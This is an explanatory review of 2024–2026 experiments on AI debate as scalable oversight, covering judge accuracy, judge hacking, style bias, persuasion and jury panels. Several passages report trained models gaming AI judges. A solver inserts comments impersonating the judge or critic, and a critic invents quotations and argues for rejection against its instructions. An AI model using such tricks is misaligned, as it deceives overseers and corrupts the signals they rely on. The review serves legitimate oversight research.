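TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the invented example, the judge's score starts at (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38), or 0.71, and falls to 0.05. Like macro-F1, the MCC gives a low score to a judge that looks accurate only because most answers are right.

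| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

Training on the true answers, which roughly shows what a perfect judge would achieve, scored 4.7 points higher than the judge alone. Debate gained 2.1 of those points, or about 45 per cent of the gap. That percentage is sensitive to small errors because both differences are small. If debate's real peak were 73.7 per cent, the lower end of its estimated range, the share would be 23 per cent. The range is probably too narrow, since it was calculated as if repeated attempts at one problem were independent.

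Debate also prevented a collapse, which matters more than the two points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy and MCC fell. A developer could use an answer key to stop training at the peak, but would not need an AI judge if they had one. With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and training past the peak did little harm. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training was spent on solving problems.

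Without a critic, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments in her written solutions, written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not appear.

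When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the model learned to please the judge faster, and most of that skill carried over to new problems. Skill learned from the true answers carried over less well. Hacking may carry over better because a trick that pleases the judge works on any problem, while a mathematical method helps with only some.

They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but after about a fifth of the training she was ignoring the instruction, because right answers earned more reward. This happened with and without a critic. This is a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal the model already has.

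### The critic learns to cheat too

Some versions of Bob were told to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only serious flaws. These versions often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved just like the versions told to make the strongest possible case against Alice. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution learns to argue for rejection, even if its instructions allow it to agree.

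Some of Bob's objections rightly pointed out skipped steps, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they accept this. Only Alice's first answer is meant to be used after training, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks make her more accurate.

Bob can lie only so much before the training stops working. In the invented example, a right answer begins with a 90 per cent chance of acceptance and a wrong one with 20 per cent, so a right answer earns 0.70 more reward on average. If Bob's lies cut these chances to 10 and 2 per cent, the advantage falls to 0.08. If he can make the judge reject everything, Alice learns nothing from the verdicts.

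In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The published results therefore depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. He also sees Alice's solution before he speaks, while she must prepare for any possible attack.

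The limits have a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. Another of their experiments suggests that the bottleneck is persuading the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for Bob to learn from.

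In a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The two results are compatible, since a solver can keep learning as long as right answers do somewhat better than wrong ones. But the studies also differed in how much there was to learn, because Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics, on which their model and judge were already close to their best. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited how long the model could reason, which made it worse at the start. Some of its later improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit. On harder problems, a model has more to gain from getting better at mathematics, and the judge makes more mistakes that can be exploited.

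### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see who benefits most from debate. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. When nobody opposed her, Alice fooled this judge faster than the stronger one. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice came close to the accuracy she had reached under the stronger judge with a critic alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, apparently because a single critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable.

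This is some of the best evidence that later turns in a debate can matter. In the experiments without training, judges mostly reached the same verdict after one message as after the full debate. The benefit resembles that of redirect in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

In debates before the weak judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem. Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematical details after hearing both. Nobody yet knows why such poor arguments led to better verdicts. Alice's reply may have prompted the judge to go back to the solution, where an invented quotation is easy to spot.

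*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment in which training also taught better habits. A small Llama model learned to debate questions about stories the judge could not see. After training, its speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words, and judges were 4 percentage points more accurate. Anthropic's earlier attempt, in 2023, had produced no significant gain. In the 2024 experiment, a consultant trained without an opponent tended to quote less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Training made the consultant more persuasive but did not make judges more accurate.

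The consultant's tricks were also more specific to one judge. The researchers had a second AI judge rate successive versions of each model. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants.

The rules of that experiment probably encouraged debaters to use evidence, because the format marked which quotations really came from the story. Bob's quotations were not marked this way. The earlier debaters also defended assigned answers, so training could make them better at arguing but could not reward them for choosing the right answer. The 2024 result is therefore about the judge's accuracy, while the 2026 result is about the solver's.

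### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training two players is slower and less stable than training one. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that training only the solver against a fixed critic might be enough. They simulated training by selecting among outputs, without changing any model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Choosing the best-scoring solution out of ten or twenty approximates the effect of training for a higher reward, and the researchers could separately select critiques in the same way.

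On programming tasks without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest produced less accurate solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the solver think for longer helped more than debate did.

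Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite view about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, training Alice against a critic that did not learn worked no better than training her with no critic. This is probably because selection is a milder test than training. Selection picks among answers the model would have given anyway, one question at a time, so it cannot develop a trick that works on every question, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge. Over thousands of training steps, Alice can learn a fixed critic's weaknesses as she can a fixed judge's. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main tests, and acknowledges that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure too weak, for a better critic to help.

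Two smaller studies found no benefit from competition, though the design of each made a benefit unlikely. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained models to write legal arguments with and without an opponent that attacked those arguments. A judge that did not know which model wrote each argument preferred the one trained with an opponent 28 times and the other 29 times, with nine ties. An early advantage of 29 per cent, based on 18 cases, disappeared when Kim tested 29 cases. However, the training reward compared the model's citations with those in a reference answer. A capable opponent cites the law on the other side, so its attacks hardly affected the score, and the models had little reason to prepare for them.

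In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training. That may be right, but their models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and often split a claim into parts that had nothing to do with it. The results are therefore weak evidence about the protocol itself, and the study did not get as far as testing obfuscated arguments.

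### How fast a judge gives way

Kenton and colleagues wrote that judge hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the model in training. This suggests that the gap in strength between the two determines how fast judge hacking worsens. In October 2026, Wang tested whether the judge's own quality matters more than this gap by training two small models, without any debate, under judges of different sizes and families. The results below are for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps.

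| Source of the reward | Model's accuracy on new problems | Share of those answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| True answers | 33% → 32% | no judge |

The model fooled judges less if they started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge's size alone was a poor predictor, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37, 67 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first.

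The evidence on speed is weaker. If the gap determined the speed, a judge with a bigger lead over its model should have held out longer. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead gave way after about 26 steps and the other after about 90. But with only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The study also hardly tests the case scalable oversight is about, in which the judge is weaker than the model it oversees. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it could solve about as many problems as the model.

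For debate, this means a developer should measure how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones with the critic present, and keep measuring during training. Comparing the models' sizes is not a substitute for this measurement. Kenton and colleagues likewise suspect that how quickly the judge deteriorates matters more than how good it is at the start.

### Questions without an answer key

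A program can check answers in competition mathematics, so training a model on it doesn't require debate. Debate would be useful for judging whether a literature review is fair, a research plan is sensible or a long piece of code is easy to maintain. There are several reasons to doubt that the results will carry over to these judgments.

A judge who suspects a trick in a mathematical argument can often redo the calculation, but a judge of a research plan has fewer ways to check, so a plausible objection and a sound one may look alike. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from good reasoning when no objective answer exists. People who judge such questions also have their own biases.

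A developer without an answer key would also struggle to set the rules. The team could confirm that its word limits worked because it could measure their effect on accuracy. On a subjective task, it could still notice if Bob won every debate, but it couldn't tell whether the limit was keeping out his best objections.

However, the mathematical task may in one respect have made debate look worse than it is. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final number was right, however she had reached it. Even if Bob exposed a faulty step, the number could still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. Exposing a faulty step would help the judge more when the reasoning itself matters, as in a safety argument.

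Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing debate on subjective tasks by using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss tricks that fool both, and there are signs that these exist. Liu and colleagues, cited by Wang, trained models on tasks without checkable answers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were harder to hack than judges that did not. Models trained under the reasoning judges scored well with a separate judge that served as the standard of truth, partly by producing answers that fooled that judge too.

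## When does an error survive a debate between AI systems?

An error can survive a debate because something other than the evidence sways the judge, or because nobody notices it, including the debater who would win by pointing it out. Experiments published in 2026 bear on both problems, and on whether larger juries, better-trained judges or more varied debaters would help.

### Same evidence, different style

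In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested whether the style of an argument can change a verdict. (This is a different Liu from the one Wang cites.) For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The judges had not read the story and saw three speeches from each side.

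The researchers then had the AI rewrite one side's later speeches in one of four styles. Each style targeted a known human weakness, such as mistaking length for quality or technical language for expertise. Half the rewrites were for the side accusing the culprit and half for the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit.

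On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a likely range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The 8.6 points are half the difference between altering one side and altering the other, so switching the style from one debater to its opponent would change about 17 verdicts in 100. A model in training could gain this advantage whether or not it was right.

The estimated effects of the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but any one of them could be due to chance. The largest was for longer speeches, which also contained an additional supporting reason, so style may not account for all of that effect.

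The 8.6 points also overstate what a rewrite chosen at random would achieve. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues showed each rewritten debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise had it written again. But this preselection makes the experiment more relevant to training, which selects arguments in much the same way over many more attempts.

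Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder.

### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them attempts to change someone's opinion about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further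 than the debaters did.

Coaching that included practice against the AI narrowed the gap between human debaters and the AI but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI wins mainly by supplying more information faster. The coaching results complicate this conclusion a little, because the coached debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims than before but were not reliably more persuasive.

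Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, and policy questions rarely have a right answer, so the study does not show that AI would mislead a debate judge. An AI opponent could supply just as much information for the other side. The judge would then have twice as much to check, which is a reason to limit speech length, as the researchers did when they trained models to debate mathematics.

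### AI judges and skilful advocates

AI judges' decisions also depend on who is arguing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (some the same model with different settings) decided the cases. The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the cases had mattered. The stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of their contests.

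Some of that is legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a better legal point. A verdict that depends on the order in which the judge sees the parties is harder to excuse. In a follow-up test, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and between 11 and 58 per cent of the verdicts changed. If each case has a right answer, one verdict in every changed pair must be wrong. The judges' error rates, averaged over both orders, were therefore at least half those figures, or about 6 to 29 per cent.

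GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill, but it also changed 58 per cent of its verdicts when the order changed. When it saw only an argument against its first verdict, it gave up that verdict 82 per cent of the time. It probably resisted skilful advocates because it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one. Anyone choosing a judge that is hard to persuade should check that it still changes its verdict when given good reasons.

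A judge can also go wrong when the opponent has argued as it should. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were about questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer.

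### Errors that nobody points out

An error can survive a debate when the judge never hears the decisive point. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues hid the stories being debated from the judges. Most of the wrong verdicts after debates were the honest debater's fault, usually because it overlooked better evidence in the story, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

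Judges tend to accept when nobody raises a convincing objection. Elasky and colleagues counted their AI judges' mistakes in 20 combinations of models and formats, some with a critic and some without. In 14 of those combinations, at least 70 per cent of the mistakes were false acceptances.

More judges might notice more errors, but only if they notice different ones. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge. The middle row of the table shows a case in between, where all three judges get the same tenth of the questions wrong and their other mistakes are unrelated.

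| | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 80% | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| One question in ten fools everyone | 80% | 86.9% | 89.6% |
| Identical mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90 per cent. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats systematic error in human judges as a separate problem from noise, which more answers can average out.

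Panels of AI judges resemble the bottom row more than the top one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models the right answer to a problem and asked whether a student's solution was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best panel of three 89.61 per cent. All five judges used in the panels were right at least 88 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, any three of them would have reached about 96 per cent.

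*Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels that looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. A panel of leading models scored 84.4 with five members and 84.7 with two, because one member, GPT-5.4, effectively decided the verdict on its own. Extra members helped more on a panel of small and medium-sized models, where the score fell from 80.8 to 73.5 as the researchers reduced the panel to two.

Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models, which reason in words before deciding, with models that return only a probability for each permitted answer. All of them judged the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. When one of the probability models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 per cent of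 the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their mistakes had been unrelated. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for uncertainty in hindsight.

Some of the shared mistakes in that study may not be real mistakes. On criteria with graded scales, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters whose answers were treated as correct. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions.

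Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two studies from 2025 that suggest the problem is general. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a panel will add least when the models being supervised are most capable.

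Debaters can also share errors. In many experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues, both debaters are copies of one model. If the researchers assign the sides, the copy opposing a wrong answer has to object to it, but it may not know the real flaw, in which case it will object to something else. A critic that is free to agree may accept the wrong answer.

### When the gap grows

For scalable oversight, debate must work when the debaters are much more capable than the supervisor. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between players of unequal ability, rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead has an expected score of about 91 per cent. For their debate game, Engels and colleagues estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the supervised model was 400 points stronger,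 and less often when the gap was larger. The estimate already allows for a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a model slightly stronger than itself. It is an extrapolation from games between existing models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

One debater may be stronger than the other, or both may be stronger than the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* predicted that a stronger debater would sometimes win when the question favoured its opponent. It also suggested that a losing debater might deliberately complicate the argument to make the result more random. Suttle and Lillis's lopsided results between strong and weak advocates fit the first prediction. The usual solution is to have the supervised model debate a copy of itself, so that both sides are equally able. But a copy is the opponent most likely to share the model's blind spots, and a different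 model may be too weak to win when it is right.

The evidence on judges weaker than both debaters is less clear. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters. Their human judges, who were presumably furthest behind, still benefited. People who were less sure of their answer beforehand improved by about four points more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

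*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports an experiment that varied the strength of the models making the case to the judge. When the judge did not learn during the experiment, accuracy fell under consultancy as these models became more capable, but stayed level under debate. However, debate did barely better than averaging the judge's opinions over randomly chosen parts of the image. The opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit. There was little sign that debate narrowed a hard question down to an easy one, which it should do in theory.

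### More varied juries

Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, warned that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and proposed diverse juries as a defence. Their argument also implies that if most jurors share a bias, adding more jurors with that bias will not remove the error.

The evidence for diversity is mixed. Carro's mixed panels of seven gained from discussion, though possibly not because their models differed, and the researchers did not test simple voting in those panels. Laddha's panels came from two model families and gained almost nothing. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss a debate with two AI models. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be chance. The researchers had assigned the two models to opposite answers, so the models acted more like extra debaters than fellow jurors.

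These figures are all averages, and Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. A dishonest debater can partly choose which claims decide the debate. In the middle row of the table, a jury of seven is right almost 90 per cent of the time on ordinary questions. But a debater that can steer every dispute to the one question in ten that every juror gets wrong will always beat that jury, and would still do so if it had seven hundred members.

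A developer could instead learn which judges to trust on which questions. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks a new jury for each item and weights its members. The system did better overall than fixed juries, but it needs more training examples that people have already scored. Those examples are scarcest for work that people cannot evaluate.

### Training the judge to look for contradictions

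The best argument for training judges to check arguments for contradictions is the debates that failed in Kenton's study. The opponent had often found the flaw, and a judge who checked the logic step by step could have used it. Liu and colleagues found something similar among people. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on matters such as motive. This is only a correlation, and people who reason well may prefer physical evidence but do better for other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which scholars have proposed for courtroom judges, but did not test any.

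Teaching judges to distrust a manipulative style would be less useful. In Liu's experiment, only 30 per cent of people correctly identified the altered side. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. They may have discounted it because they noticed the style, but the question came after the verdict, so they may instead have been readier to call it biased because they had already rejected it. The altered side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates, so distrusting it would have been a mistake about as often as it helped.

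In the image experiment, training the judge made debate and consultancy about equally effective, so a well-trained judge may need an opponent less. But this was a toy task, and the judge could learn from correct answers. Looking for contradictions also doesn't help against a consistent false story or an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can locate.

### Debaters from different families

A debater from another company's model family might notice errors that a copy would miss. The two 2025 studies suggest the benefit will be smaller than one would hope, because errors are correlated across companies too.

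In the closest direct test, Laddha and colleagues had three models, either different models or copies of one, criticise each other's verdicts over several rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration they tried. But the models were trying to agree on a verdict and had no separate judge to persuade, so the result is better evidence about discussion among jurors than about debate between opponents.

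A developer can measure whether a particular critic is useful. *Reasoning Jury* decided which juror to drop by counting, for each juror, the faulty steps that only that juror found. On problems with known answers, a developer could similarly count the mistakes that a candidate critic catches but a copy of the solver misses. A critic that scores near zero offers little protection, even if it comes from a different model family.
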